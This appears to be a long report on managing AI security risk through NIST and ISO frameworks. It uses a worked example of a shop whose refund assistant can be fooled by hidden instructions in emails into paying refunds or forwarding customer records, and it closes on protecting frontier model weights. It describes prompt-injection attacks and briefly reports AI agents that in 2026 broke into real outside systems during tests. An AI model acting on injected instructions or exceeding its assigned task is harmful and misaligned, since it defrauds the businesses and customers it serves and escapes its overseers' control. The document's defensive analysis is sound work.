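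The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is more specific. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), from the European Commission's digital policy department, explains that developers must allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. These responsibilities resemble the three lines model with board oversight added. GOVERN 2 calls for "empowered" teams but doesn't specify what they need, although MEASURE 1.3 involves assessors who didn't build the system.

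Under GOVERN 6, organisations need policies for the risks of third-party software and data, and a contingency plan for failures in third-party systems "deemed to be high-risk". The shop has to decide which systems those are, since the label is separate from the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses. The rented model is an obvious candidate. A small software library that handles email attachments is easier to overlook, and an attacker might prefer it for that reason.

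Under MEASURE 2.7, the system's security and resilience, "as identified in the MAP function", are "evaluated and documented". The tests can therefore only be as good as the mapping. If the mapping omits the assistant's ability to send mail, nobody will test whether an injected message can make it forward customer records.

The second phrase sets no pass mark. A company could find that every injection works, document this and still satisfy MEASURE 2.7. MEASURE 2.6, which covers safety, is stricter because it requires the remaining risk to stay within the organisation's tolerance. For security, the organisation has to make that comparison later, under "manage", when it decides whether the system should go live. The shop would do better to write its tolerance into the test plan, so that the testers know before they start what result would stop the launch.

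### Security as one of seven qualities

NIST lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. The table applies them to the refund assistant and, for each one other than security, gives one way a security control could interfere with it.

| Characteristic | What it means for the refund assistant | How a security control could harm it |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | It pays the refunds that the returns policy allows | A filter blocks genuine complaints |
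| Safe | A report of a dangerous product reaches a person quickly | The report sits in a quarantine folder |
| Secure and resilient | Hidden instructions gain an attacker little, and staff can cope if it goes down | – |
| Accountable and transparent | Customers know that they are dealing with AI and whom to complain to | Secrecy about fraud checks makes a refusal hard to contest |
| Explainable and interpretable | Staff can find out why it refused a claim | A component that returns only "yes" or "no" leaks less and explains less |
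| Privacy-enhanced | It uses only the customer data it needs | Detailed logs store more personal data |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Customers with imperfect English get the same treatment | A filter mistakes unusual phrasing for an attack |

NIST distinguishes security from resilience. A secure system prevents unauthorised access and use, while a resilient one keeps working through unexpected events, or fails gracefully and recovers. The shop's service is resilient if staff can answer complaints by hand on the same day that an attack forces the shop to turn off the assistant. The same preparation would help if the model provider had a power cut.

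Under the AI RMF, a security team has to consider how a filter affects everyone else, as well as whether it stops attacks, because NIST regards a highly secure but unfair system as undesirable. The framework also covers harm to individuals and society, as well as to the organisation. If an injected email makes the assistant leak customer records, the shop's assessment should include the harm to those customers even if the shop loses no money.

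Because NIST doesn't rank the seven characteristics for every case, there is a risk that a manager who finds a control inconvenient will describe its removal as a gain for usefulness or transparency. NIST acknowledges that analyses can reveal trade-offs but "do not answer questions about how to navigate the tradeoff". It wants organisations to resolve them openly, with reasons they can defend. Who should resolve them depends on what is at stake.

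### Openness against model theft

Suppose the shop has trained its own image model to check photographs of damaged goods, and shows customers the model's confidence score, such as "87% likely to be damaged". An honest customer with a low score would know to take a clearer picture, but a fraudster could make small changes to a photograph of an undamaged vase and keep the ones that raised the score. With enough queries, someone could also use the scores to train a copy of the model.

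Researchers have recovered a layer of commercial language models using information about probabilities that the providers' interfaces gave out. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces afterwards. NIST advises organisations to weigh transparency against "the need to safeguard proprietary information".

The shop can usually tell people what they need to know without disclosing everything. A customer whose photograph fails needs to know whether to retake it and how to reach a person, but doesn't need the score. An auditor may need the scores, but can see them under a confidentiality agreement. The head of customer service should decide what to disclose, after the CISO has explained how much each extra piece of information would help an attacker. If showing the score proves to be a mistake, the shop can remove it the next day.

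Publishing a model's weights is different because it can't be undone. It has advantages for a developer: outsiders can study the model, a shop can run it without sending customers' emails to another company, and the weights no longer need protecting from theft. But any attacker can also study the model at leisure and remove its safeguards. Because the choice is permanent and affects people far outside the company, the chief executive or the board should make it, rather than a research team that wants its paper to have more impact. Whoever decides should ask what outsiders would do with the weights that they couldn't do with test results or supervised access.

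### Detailed logging against privacy

Security staff want detailed logs so they can trace a strange refund to its cause. The incident practices from NIST, NSA and CISA include monitoring for unexpected activity and collecting, retaining and analysing evidence.

Privacy staff have reason to object. On 8 December 2026, NIST (2026) finalised version 1.1 of its Privacy Framework, a voluntary guide to managing privacy risk that companies can use alongside the agency's cybersecurity guidance. *NIST updates privacy guidance on how AI can infer sensitive details* (Pogorelec, 2026) draws attention to information that people never shared but that an AI system can work out. A customer who returns a blood-pressure monitor because the cuff is too small hasn't told the shop about a medical condition, but the assistant may still record one in its notes on the case.

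Logging only a reference to each email doesn't solve this, because an investigator also needs the assistant's summary, its notes and the form it passed to the payment component. An illness the assistant inferred would appear in those outputs.

More logging can also weaken security. A year of detailed notes on customers is worth stealing, and an attacker who reads the logs can learn which tricks the shop has noticed.

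In the shop, the head of data should decide, since that person already controls who may use customer records. Legal staff should first rule out anything the law forbids. EU data protection law, for example, lets a company keep personal data only for as long as it needs the data for a stated purpose, so the company can't keep data just because it might be useful one day. The CISO then has to justify each item in the log by describing an attack that investigators couldn't reconstruct without it.

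The shop can sensibly base the retention period on how long fraud takes to come to light. If the finance department checks refunds every three months, deleting the assistant's notes after 30 days would destroy most of the evidence before anyone looked. Keeping them for four months would cover the check and leave time to investigate. The shop could restrict access to investigators during those four months, then delete the notes automatically. Checking refunds monthly would catch fraud sooner and let the shop delete the notes sooner.

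### Strict filtering against usefulness

A made-up example shows the trade-off with filters. Suppose the shop receives 10,000 emails a month, ten of which contain hidden instructions. The filter catches nine of those ten but also wrongly blocks 2% of the genuine emails, or about 200. Roughly 96% of the emails it blocks are therefore from honest customers.

A stricter setting catches all ten attacks but blocks 8% of genuine emails, or about 800. The shop stops one more attack a month but blocks about 600 more genuine emails. If sorting out each wrongly blocked email takes £3 of staff time, stopping that extra attack costs about £1,800.

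Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the attack could have done. If refunds over £50 need staff approval in the payment system, the shop would be spending £1,800 to save £50. If the assistant can send the whole customer database to a stranger, £1,800 is cheap, though removing the assistant's access to the database would cost even less. The right filter setting therefore depends on the other controls, and a security team that doesn't know about the refund cap will probably make the filter too strict.

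An average can also hide unfairness. The 2% average could mean that the filter wrongly blocks 1% of emails from most customers but 15% from those who use a translation program, because the program's odd phrasing looks like an attack. The team that runs the filter won't notice unless it counts wrongly blocked emails separately for different groups.

The head of customer service can choose any setting that keeps the remaining risk within the shop's tolerance, because that department deals with the angry customers. The CISO supplies the estimates of attacks and losses. The chief operating officer decides on any looser setting.

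### The revision

NIST calls the AI RMF a living document and had planned a formal review by 2028, but the White House brought the revision forward. Its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

None of those subjects is security, and the instruction doesn't apply to MEASURE 2.7, but it could still affect security by accident. GOVERN 3 opens with workforce diversity, equity and inclusion, but its second subcategory covers defining the roles of the people who oversee AI systems. An editor who deleted the whole category would also delete the provision that gives the shop a reason to decide who checks the assistant's large refunds. The instruction doesn't mention bias, so the fairness characteristic is less likely to be affected than it might seem.

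On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) announced a draft of the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0 and asked for public comment. The new name follows the September order on the term "super intelligence". NIST's diagram of the draft still shows govern, map, measure and manage, so a company that has organised its work under those headings can probably keep doing so.

The headings don't show whether NIST has changed the provisions underneath. For security, the most useful change would be a pass mark in MEASURE 2.7 like the one MEASURE 2.6 already has for safety. GOVERN 2.3 would be stronger if it required organisations to name the executive who takes responsibility. Dropping or merging any of the listed characteristics would also change which conflicts an organisation has to notice. The text is a draft, so an organisation halfway through applying version 1.0 has no reason to stop.

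### Is a voluntary framework worth much?

A company can adopt the parts of the AI RMF it likes, ignore the rest and tell customers that it follows NIST. The agency doesn't certify anyone, so there is no NIST certificate for customers to ask for.

Defenders reply that the flexibility is deliberate, because NIST wrote the framework for organisations of every size and sector. A fixed list of duties that suited a large bank would overwhelm a ten-person business. Lawmakers can also attach legal consequences to following NIST's guidance. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 protects a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review, if it substantially complies with NIST's companion guidance on generative AI or a similar recognised framework.

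Regulators can also address the same topics with more authority. OCC (2026), guidance from the agency that supervises US national banks, gives examiners a framework for evaluating how banks use AI, including in payments and customer service. It has separate headings for cybersecurity, privacy, suppliers, testing and internal audit. A bank with a refund assistant should therefore expect examiners to ask about much of what the AI RMF covers.

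The reply is convincing for banks, but less so for an ordinary online shop, which no examiner will inspect. There, the framework mostly helps people who already want to do the work.

### Can anyone measure trustworthiness?

Researchers struggle to turn qualities such as resilience into numbers. *Trustworthy AI is becoming harder to define* (2026), from the European research project HIVEMIND, describes a workshop in Munich where Sandra Mitrovic presented work on resilience in multi-agent systems. Participants asked how researchers could eventually measure resilience with concrete metrics. They also found the field fragmented, with many researchers each working on a single aspect of trustworthiness.

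Under NIST's MEASURE 1.1, organisations should write down the risks that they can't or won't measure. This at least keeps readers from mistaking a gap in the test report for a good result. NIST's companion playbook suggests some practical security metrics, such as how long testers take to get past a defence and how quickly staff respond to an incident.

NIST is also building better tests. In 2026, it sought comments on TEVV-Athlon, a framework for evaluating AI systems. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a service that grades models in selected areas using data that only the platform has, so developers can't train their models on the answers.

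This should make comparisons between models more reliable. But a model's grade is a poor guide to the security of a refund assistant built on it, because so much of the risk comes from the tools and limits the shop adds. The shop needs its own measurement, and could get one by planting hidden instructions in test emails and counting how many lead to money leaving the payment system. That count is a better measure than the share of attacks the filter catches, since an attack that gets through the filter does little damage if the refund cap then limits it.

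### Does the framework take attackers seriously enough?

The Foundation for American Innovation's blog post *NIST’s Artificial Intelligence Framework Should Address Low-Probability, High-Impact Risks* (2022) complained that the framework's first draft paid too little attention to unlikely disasters and called for a smarter approach to them. Version 1.0 does say that when catastrophic risks are present, organisations should safely stop developing or deploying the system until they can manage those risks.

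The complaint about attackers is harder to answer. The AI RMF has only one subcategory on security, and it bases its estimates of likelihood on expected use, past uses of similar systems and public reports of incidents (MAP 5.1). That is a good way to estimate how often the assistant will misread an order number, but a poor way to estimate attacks, because an attacker looks for the use that nobody expected. A sentence that fools the assistant might never appear by chance in a million honest emails, but a fraudster who finds it could send it a thousand times in a night.

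NIST usually addresses a gap like this with a separate document. Its Generative AI Profile, from July 2024, applies the framework to generative models and recommends testing against prompt injection, data poisoning and model extraction. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) proposes a profile for critical infrastructure. NIST's AI safety institute, then called US AISI, drafted guidelines on the misuse of powerful models and added material in 2025 for companies other than the developers. The November 2026 draft of NIST's attack catalogue covers agents in detail.

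Dividing the work this way is reasonable, since attacks change much faster than an executive's duties, but it disadvantages small organisations. A manager at the shop who reads only the AI RMF will learn to assign roles and document tests, but won't learn that a line of white text in an email can trigger a refund. Before the shop estimates any likelihood under MAP 5.1, someone should go through the attack catalogue and consider how a person trying to steal the shop's money would use each attack.

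## How does AI security fit into existing security programmes and the enterprise risk register?

The shop works through the attack catalogue and gets a list of ways someone could steal from it through the refund assistant. It then has to decide where that list belongs. A company of any size probably already has a security programme, a catalogue of controls to pick from, and a register of its main risks. If it set up a second version of each for AI, two teams would assess the same payment system and might disagree.

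According to NIST, participants at its first workshop on AI and cybersecurity, in April 2025, generally agreed that AI risk is organisational risk and wanted less duplication between frameworks. The injected refund is a good test of whether existing arrangements can handle AI risk. It belongs in the security programme, where the CISO sets goals, and among the controls that engineers build. It also belongs in the enterprise risk register, where leaders weigh it against risks such as warehouse fires and lawsuits when deciding what to fund.

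### The security programme

Many security programmes use NIST's Cybersecurity Framework (CSF). Version 2.0, published in February 2024, groups 106 outcomes, such as keeping tested backups of data, under six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. The CSF is voluntary and doesn't prescribe how to achieve an outcome. A company records which outcomes it achieves now and which it wants to achieve, then works on the gaps. NIST also publishes "community profiles", which adapt the list to a sector or technology.

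The draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) goes through all 106 of the framework's outcomes and notes what AI changes in three focus areas: protecting AI systems ("Secure"), using AI for cyber defence ("Defend") and resisting attackers who use AI ("Thwart"). The refund assistant comes under Secure. Thwart matters even to a company with no AI of its own, because criminals can still send it convincing phishing emails written by AI.

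Each outcome has a proposed priority in each focus area: 1 for high, 2 for moderate and 3 for "foundational". Here are two of the outcomes, with the main advice in each area:

| Outcome | Secure | Defend | Thwart |
|---|---|---|---|
| GV.RR-02 (Govern): the organisation sets, communicates and enforces roles and authority for cybersecurity risk | **3.** Decide who is accountable for what autonomous systems do | **1.** Assign responsibility for automated defences, such as blocking traffic | **2.** Assign staff to strengthen defences |
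| PR.AA-05 (Protect): a policy sets access permissions, with least privilege and separation of duties | **1.** Consider new permission policies, because AI systems can interact unpredictably | **2.** Review the privileges of defensive agents from time to time | **1.** Usual practices apply; keep access controls strong against AI-assisted theft of passwords and keys |

For the shop, PR.AA-05 means giving the assistant its own account with only the permissions it needs. GV.RR-02 means that a particular person answers for the refunds it pays. A company that followed the Secure ratings literally would write the permission policy now and settle accountability for the assistant later. That order is odd, because someone with authority has to approve the permissions. Megas and colleagues describe the rating as a "subjective exercise" and warn that "foundational" doesn't mean low priority, which makes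 the label hard to use.

Much of the draft supports the view that AI security is mostly ordinary cybersecurity. In the Secure column, the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply" appears against 18 of the 31 Govern outcomes. The draft sometimes applies the phrase too broadly. One of the 18 outcomes is about deciding how to respond to risks, but the advice to prepare specific responses to prompt injection and data poisoning is in the Defend column, where an organisation that uses no AI for defence has little reason to look. The phrase also appears in all three columns for the cybersecurity roles of suppliers and customers, although developers and deployers have hardly settled how to divide their duties.

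### What reviewers thought of the draft

NIST received more than 1,400 comments, and its *Discussion Essay* (2026), written for an April working session, reports that reviewers found the priority ratings unclear. NIST would prefer to remove them. Hospitals and shops have different priorities, and a company that uses two profiles could end up with conflicting ratings. A low rating might also make it harder for a manager to get money for something very important to their company.

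These are good reasons, but a shop with one security specialist can't work on 106 outcomes at once and would lose some help in choosing which to do first. NIST also considered a scale showing how much AI changes each outcome. That might have been more useful to the shop than the old ratings or no ratings, because it would have shown where the existing programme falls short.

NIST also wants to replace "standard cybersecurity practices apply" with "No AI-specific cybersecurity program considerations were identified". The new wording is clumsy but more accurate, because it means that NIST found nothing to add. Readers could take the old wording as reassurance that their current practices were enough.

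Other reviewers wanted to know which outcomes were meant for developers, which for deployers and which for users. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), written for a May session, proposes a list of roles that companies could match to each outcome. A company could then turn the Profile into a RACI chart and show an auditor that each outcome has someone responsible for it. NIST acknowledges that the list could make the Profile too rigid, since companies divide up jobs differently.

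Reviewers disagreed about an "AI bill of materials", a list of the components in an AI system. Some thought auditors needed one, while others thought the standards and tools were too immature. NIST's suggested minimum has fifteen items, including the model version, the fine-tuning data and the system prompt. The shop would already have several of these in its inventory of components and its prompt history.

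The Center for Cybersecurity Policy summarises comments from two industry groups that it runs. The Cybersecurity Coalition wanted more on agents, on how to tell human and AI identities apart, and on how NIST's frameworks fit together. The Hacking Policy Council wanted a clearer distinction between security risks and problems such as bias, because companies find, fix and disclose them in different ways. The distinction is sensible for handling reports from outsiders, but the shop's email filter shows that one control can cause both kinds of problem.

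In SiliconANGLE's *NIST releases draft AI cybersecurity framework profile to guide secure AI adoption* (2025), Melissa Ruzzi of the security company AppOmni complains that the draft has no guidance for systems in which one AI directs another. This gap is serious because when Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL in multi-agent systems, the few successful attacks occurred in the handover from one agent to the next.

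Companies will have to wait for the answers. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) lists further requests from a January meeting, including worked use cases and a Profile that stays stable over time. NIST has since renamed the project, and its *Cyber SI Profile* page gives the status as "Reviewing Comments". The shop can already use the draft as a checklist, but it shouldn't build an audit around ratings that NIST will probably delete.

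### The controls

An outcome such as "least privilege" does not specify what engineers should build. Many organisations use NIST's Special Publication (SP) 800-53 for that. It is a catalogue of more than a thousand security and privacy controls and enhancements, which US federal agencies must use and companies often borrow from. The draft Profile links each outcome to controls in the catalogue. For example, it links PR.AA-05 to control AC-6, which limits users, and programs acting for them, to the access their tasks require.

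An engineer who reads AC-6 will learn that the refund assistant should have few permissions, but not that a model that reads strangers' emails shouldn't be able to issue refunds.

A control overlay can add this kind of detail. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines overlays as fully specified sets of controls, enhancements and extra guidance, made by tailoring a general baseline. An overlay for agents might keep AC-6, add that any component exposed to outside text must not be able to move money, and drop controls that make no sense for agents.

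NIST started its AI overlays project in August 2025 under the name COSAiS, and the project has had its current name since 20 October 2026. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists five planned overlays, for generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single agents, systems of several agents, and AI developers. The only draft on the page is an annotated outline for predictive AI, from January 2026. That overlay could help with the shop's model for checking photographs of damaged goods, since predictive AI covers systems that classify or forecast. The refund assistant needs the overlay for generative assistants or single agents, and the shop will have to do its own tailoring until NIST drafts those overlays.

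SAFE-AI, which MITRE published in 2025, links known attacks on AI systems, taken from MITRE's public ATLAS catalogue, to the controls in SP 800-53. It divides a system into its environment, AI platform, model and data, so that an assessor can check whether the existing controls deal with the threats to each part.

Suppose the shop's assessor reaches prompt injection. One relevant control is SI-10, which requires a system to check that its inputs are valid. The shop's website already does this by rejecting letters in the order form's quantity box. But the assistant has to accept ordinary English, and a hidden instruction is valid English. The assessor should therefore mark SI-10 as only a partial answer and look for another control, such as AC-6, to limit what a successful injection can do. SAFE-AI is useful because it leads the assessor to re-examine a control already marked as met. It doesn't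 measure how well the additional control works, so the shop still has to test that.

Customers may also ask the shop about frameworks it doesn't use. The *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security, can save the shop some work. It matches 51 vulnerabilities in generative AI to controls in 25 frameworks, including those of NIST and ISO. One cap on refunds might count towards several of these frameworks, but the extra matches don't make the shop any safer.

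### What an ISO certificate shows

Many companies, especially outside the US, organise their security around standards from ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies. Three of these standards could apply to the refund assistant:

| Standard | Subject | What it adds for the refund risk | Certificate available? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 (2022) | Management system for information security | An assessed risk with an owner and a treatment plan | Yes |
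| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | Management system for AI | An assessment of how the assistant affects customers and others | Yes |
| ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) | Guidance on managing AI risk | Help with identifying and analysing risks that are particular to AI | No |

A management system is the set of policies, roles, audits and reviews an organisation uses to direct one area of its work. Under ISO/IEC 27001, a company assesses its security risks, chooses how to treat them, and compares its choices with a list of 93 controls. It records which controls apply, and why, in a "statement of applicability". ISO/IEC 42001 works similarly but has 38 controls on matters such as data quality, the AI lifecycle and suppliers. Security is only one part of that standard, so a company that relied on it alone could still have weak passwords on its servers.

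ISO/IEC 23894 adapts ISO's general guidance on risk management to AI. It contains advice and no requirements, so an auditor has nothing to certify.

A company that already follows ISO/IEC 27001 doesn't have to start again for AI. ISO/IEC 42001 is also certifiable and has the same basic structure, so one internal audit and one management review can serve both standards. The company can add the refund assistant to its existing risk assessment and use ISO/IEC 42001 for questions a security team would normally miss, such as what happens to a customer whose valid claim the assistant rejects.

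Independent certification bodies, not ISO, issue the certificates. They read a company's documents, interview its staff and check a sample of its records. A certificate usually lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. It is evidence that the company was running a management system that met the standard, within a stated scope, at the time of the audit. This gives a buyer some assurance, because a company with no owners for its risks and no internal audits should fail.

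The certificate doesn't show that the assistant can resist a prompt injection, because the auditors may never have attacked it. The auditors also don't choose the company's risk tolerance, so a company willing to lose $1 million a year to fraud can get the same certificate as one that will accept only $1,000. The scope of a software vendor's certificate might also cover its head office and data centre but leave out the product the shop is buying.

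A buyer should therefore ask for the certificate, its scope, the statement of applicability and recent red-team results for the product. No single certificate can show whether certified companies suffer fewer breaches.

### Putting a price on the refund risk

The shop's leaders might have to choose between a control on refunds and new sprinklers for the warehouse. They can't compare the two risks if the refund risk is "high" on a security chart and the fire risk is a sum of money in an insurance quotation. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) announces a draft guide, SP 800-221 Revision 1, that would have organisations describe technology risks in financial, mission and reputational terms so that executives can compare them with other risks.

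The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the shop has started selling office equipment to other companies and hasn't yet limited the size of refunds. A fraudster orders $50,000 worth of laptops, keeps them, and emails a complaint containing a hidden instruction to refund the whole order. The payment system's other checks wouldn't stop the refund, because the order is real, nobody has refunded it before, and the money goes back to the original card.

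If four such attacks succeed in an average year, the expected loss is 4 × $50,000, or $200,000 a year. The leaders' tolerance for this risk is $25,000 a year.

The shop is considering two controls. A filter on incoming email costs $30,000 a year and stops 75% of the attacks, so one a year still succeeds and the expected loss falls to $50,000. The alternative is a cap in the payment system, which would refund up to $1,000 on an order automatically and send anything larger to a person for approval. With the cap, each attack gains at most $1,000, so the expected loss falls to $4,000. The cap costs $40,000 a year: $5,000 for engineering and $35,000 for staff to review 1,750 large refunds at $20 each.

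| Option | Yearly cost of controls | Expected yearly loss | Total | Within tolerance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new control | $0 | $200,000 | $200,000 | No |
| Filter | $30,000 | $50,000 | $80,000 | No |
| Cap with approval | $40,000 | $4,000 | $44,000 | Yes |
| Both | $70,000 | $1,000 | $71,000 | Yes |

The cap is the cheapest option overall. Adding the filter to it would cost $30,000 and save only $3,000.

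Some common ways of comparing controls would favour the wrong one here. The filter prevents $5.00 of losses for every dollar spent, against $4.90 for the cap, so a manager who ranked controls by return would choose the filter, even though it leaves twice as much risk as the leaders will tolerate. Counting blocked attacks in a security report would make the cap look useless, because the cap makes attacks less profitable without blocking any.

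The $4,000 figure is correct only if the cap applies to the whole order and staff refuse the fraudulent requests that reach them. If the cap applied to each payment, an attacker could get the assistant to split a $50,000 refund into fifty payments of $1,000. If four fraudsters a year each ask for $50,000 and staff wrongly approve one request in eight, the expected annual loss from those approvals alone is $25,000, which uses up the whole tolerance.

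### When attackers learn to beat the filter

The filter's 75% was measured against past attacks. Fraudsters will adapt to the filter, just as researchers tailored attacks to published defences and usually got past them.

Suppose that after a year the filter stops only 25% of attacks. Three attacks a year succeed, the expected loss is $150,000, and the total cost is $180,000. If the filter stops working altogether, the total is $230,000, and the shop would have been better off without it. The filter would have to stop at least 87.5% of attacks to stay within the tolerance. It would have to stop 93% every year to match the total cost of the cap, even as attackers try to get around it.

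The cap is more robust because it is outside the model, but attackers can adapt by sending more emails. If 40 attacks a year got through to the assistant instead of 4, the expected loss with the cap would be $40,000, which is above the tolerance again. The expected loss stays within the tolerance only if no more than 25 attacks a year get through.

So the shop has to keep counting refunds even if it chooses the cap. This fits NIST's recommendation to monitor and update continuously. A sudden increase in refunds just below $1,000 would be a warning sign, and the shop could respond by having staff approve every refund on a new customer's first order.

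### Who should choose between the filter and the cap?

Email filters and prompt injection sound like matters for the CISO, who can probably buy a filter from the security budget without asking anyone. But the cap changes how the company handles refunds: it makes 1,750 honest customers a year wait for a person, and somebody has to find the staff. The CISO can't order another department to do this, and doesn't know whether business customers will put up with a two-day wait.

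The decision should belong to the person who owns the refund process, which in this shop is the finance director. The director bears both the fraud losses and the cost of the approvals, and so has a reason to weigh both. The director also knows facts about the refunds that could change the answer and that studying language models would not reveal. For example, if 1,050 of the 1,750 large refunds are for between $1,000 and $2,000, raising the cap to $2,000 would leave only 700 to review and cut the cost of the control from $40,000 to $19,000. The expected loss would double to $8,000, but the total would fall from $44,000 to $27,000.

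The CISO still has an important part in the decision, because the director needs estimates of how many attacks to expect and how quickly the filter will get worse, and may be tempted to believe the vendor's figures. The CISO should put any disagreement with the director in writing.

ISO/IEC 27001 also gives this role to risk owners, who must approve the treatment plan and accept the residual risk. In the shop's responsibility chart, the chief operating officer accepts the residual risk. If the director chose the filter to avoid the trouble of approvals, the chief operating officer would have to ask the board to raise the tolerance before accepting the remaining $50,000.

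The board should be reluctant to raise its risk tolerance just because losses have risen, since a tolerance that always rises with losses doesn't limit them. Megas and colleagues advise organisations to adjust their risk tolerance as threats change, but an increase in fraud doesn't make the shop any better able to afford the losses.

### How reliable is "four a year"?

The frequency of attacks is the least certain number in the example. The shop knows roughly what an order is worth and what its staff cost, but it can only guess how many fraudsters will try this attack next year and how many will succeed.

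Suppose the figure comes from the shop's own records, which show four successful attacks last year. Even if attacks arrive independently and at a steady rate, four in one year is consistent with a long-run average of about one to ten a year (a 95% confidence interval). The expected loss without controls could therefore be from about $55,000 to $510,000. Even a shop that had seen no attacks in its first year could have a true average as high as three a year.

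The real uncertainty is larger. Attacks aren't independent, because a fraudster who finds a wording that works will use it again or sell it. The records also include only attacks that somebody noticed. Last year's rate may be a poor guide after the shop changes its model or a new technique appears online. Megas and colleagues observe that AI systems are less predictable than other software and that organisations need to calculate their risk differently, but they don't provide a method.

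The shop doesn't need an accurate figure to make this decision. With the costs given above, the $1,000 cap is cheaper than either the filter or doing nothing if the shop expects about one attack a year or more, so the choice is the same whether the true number is four or ten. When an estimate is this poor, working out how wrong it would have to be to change the decision is more useful than arguing over it.

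Some years will also be worse than average. If the filter works as advertised, one attack a year succeeds on average. But if attacks are independent, about one year in four will have two or more successful attacks, and the shop will lose at least $100,000. The leaders should specify whether their $25,000 limit applies to an average year or a bad one.

### Into the leaders' register

Once the finance director has chosen the cap, the shop can write an entry like this in the risk register for its AI systems:

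| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scenario | A customer keeps the goods and uses hidden instructions in an email to get a refund |
| Estimate before treatment | 4 a year (plausible range 1 to 10), $50,000 each |
| Response | Reduce the risk: automatic refunds up to $1,000 per order, human approval above that |
| Cost of response | $40,000 a year |
| Remaining expected loss | $4,000 a year (plausible range $1,000 to $10,000) |
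| Owner | Finance director |
| Review | Every three months, or after any new tool, new model or rise in small refunds |

NIST has a series of guides on how such entries reach an organisation's leaders. *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025), known as IR 8286, is the main guide and replaces the 2020 edition. A companion guide covers how to estimate the likelihood and impact of each scenario and record them in a register. Teams keep detailed registers for their own systems. Managers combine the related entries, and leaders receive a much shorter enterprise register, from which they pick the risks that matter most to the whole organisation.

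Instructions go the other way. Leaders first state their risk appetite, a broad description of the risks they are willing to take, such as "we accept some fraud in return for fast refunds". Managers turn this into specific tolerances, such as $25,000 a year for injected refunds. Without that figure, the finance director could not have known that the filter wasn't good enough.

Witte's draft of SP 800-221 Revision 1 covers the same route for all technology risks, including privacy, supply chains and AI. It came out on 22 October 2026, and NIST took comments until 7 December. The draft allows several ways of quantifying risk. It also has organisations use the register for staffing decisions, such as how to staff the approvals the cap requires. If each approval takes half an hour, 1,750 of them take 875 hours, or about half of one employee's working year. If the shop adopts the cap without providing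 that time, staff will soon be approving refunds without reading them.

An expected loss of $4,000 is too small to interest leaders by itself, but small entries can add up. Suppose the shop has ten AI assistants in different departments, each with a remaining expected loss of $20,000 a year. Every department is within its own $25,000 tolerance, but the company's total expected loss is $200,000 a year. Leaders would miss this if each department reported only "medium" or "within tolerance", because those ratings can't be added together.

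Even the $200,000 could be misleading. If all ten assistants use the same rented model, a new injection technique might work on all of them in the same week, making a bad year much worse than it would be for ten unrelated risks. The enterprise register should therefore have an entry for the shared model, with an owner who can switch suppliers or shut down every assistant at once, because none of the ten department heads could do either.

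Expressing everything in money also leaves out harm to customers that the shop never has to pay for. The register entry should go to the leaders with an assessment of effects on people outside the company, of the kind ISO/IEC 42001 requires.

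## How do frontier AI companies organise security?

The shop could estimate its refund risk because it knew roughly what one fraudulent refund would cost, and its payment system capped each loss at a small amount. Frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models, have no such cap for their largest risk, the theft of a leading model's weights. The developer can't take back copied weights, and nobody knows what the thief will do with them.

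This also matters to the shop, because its assistant runs on a rented model. An attacker with the weights could test hidden instructions on a private copy, where the provider couldn't see the attempts, and then send the shop the one that worked.

### Why these companies are unusual targets

A model's weights are files produced by years of research and expensive computing. A thief who copies them gets the model without paying to develop it, and can then train away its safeguards. A stolen model could therefore be very valuable to a rival company, and even more valuable to someone who wants help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

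That makes the weights attractive to governments. An intelligence agency can bribe an employee, tamper with hardware before delivery, or work on one target for years, and it doesn't need to profit from the theft. Most companies' security relies partly on attackers giving up and finding an easier victim, but a state that wants one particular model is unlikely to do that.

Frontier companies also use their own models as agents to write code and run experiments on internal systems. An agent might follow an injected instruction or act beyond its assigned task, as several did in 2026 when they broke into real outside systems during tests. The security team therefore has to protect the model from theft and also treat it as a possible insider threat.

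### RAND's five security levels

In 2024 the American research institute RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, in which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues worked out what it would take to stop different kinds of thief. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from a co-author's company, explains that they identified 38 ways to attack and estimated how feasible each was for each type of attacker. They defined five security levels (SLs) by the strongest attacker that a company at that level could probably stop:

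| Level | Attacker | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agency on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
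| SL5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

This scale is useful to a board because it shows which attackers the defences should stop. At SL3, they should stop a criminal gang but probably won't stop a determined state. A director would learn little about this from hearing that the company encrypts its weights.

SL5 is still mostly an aspiration. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national programme to reach it, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to write the requirements for data centres. Some companies may have more basic work to do. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, mentions that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' laptops.

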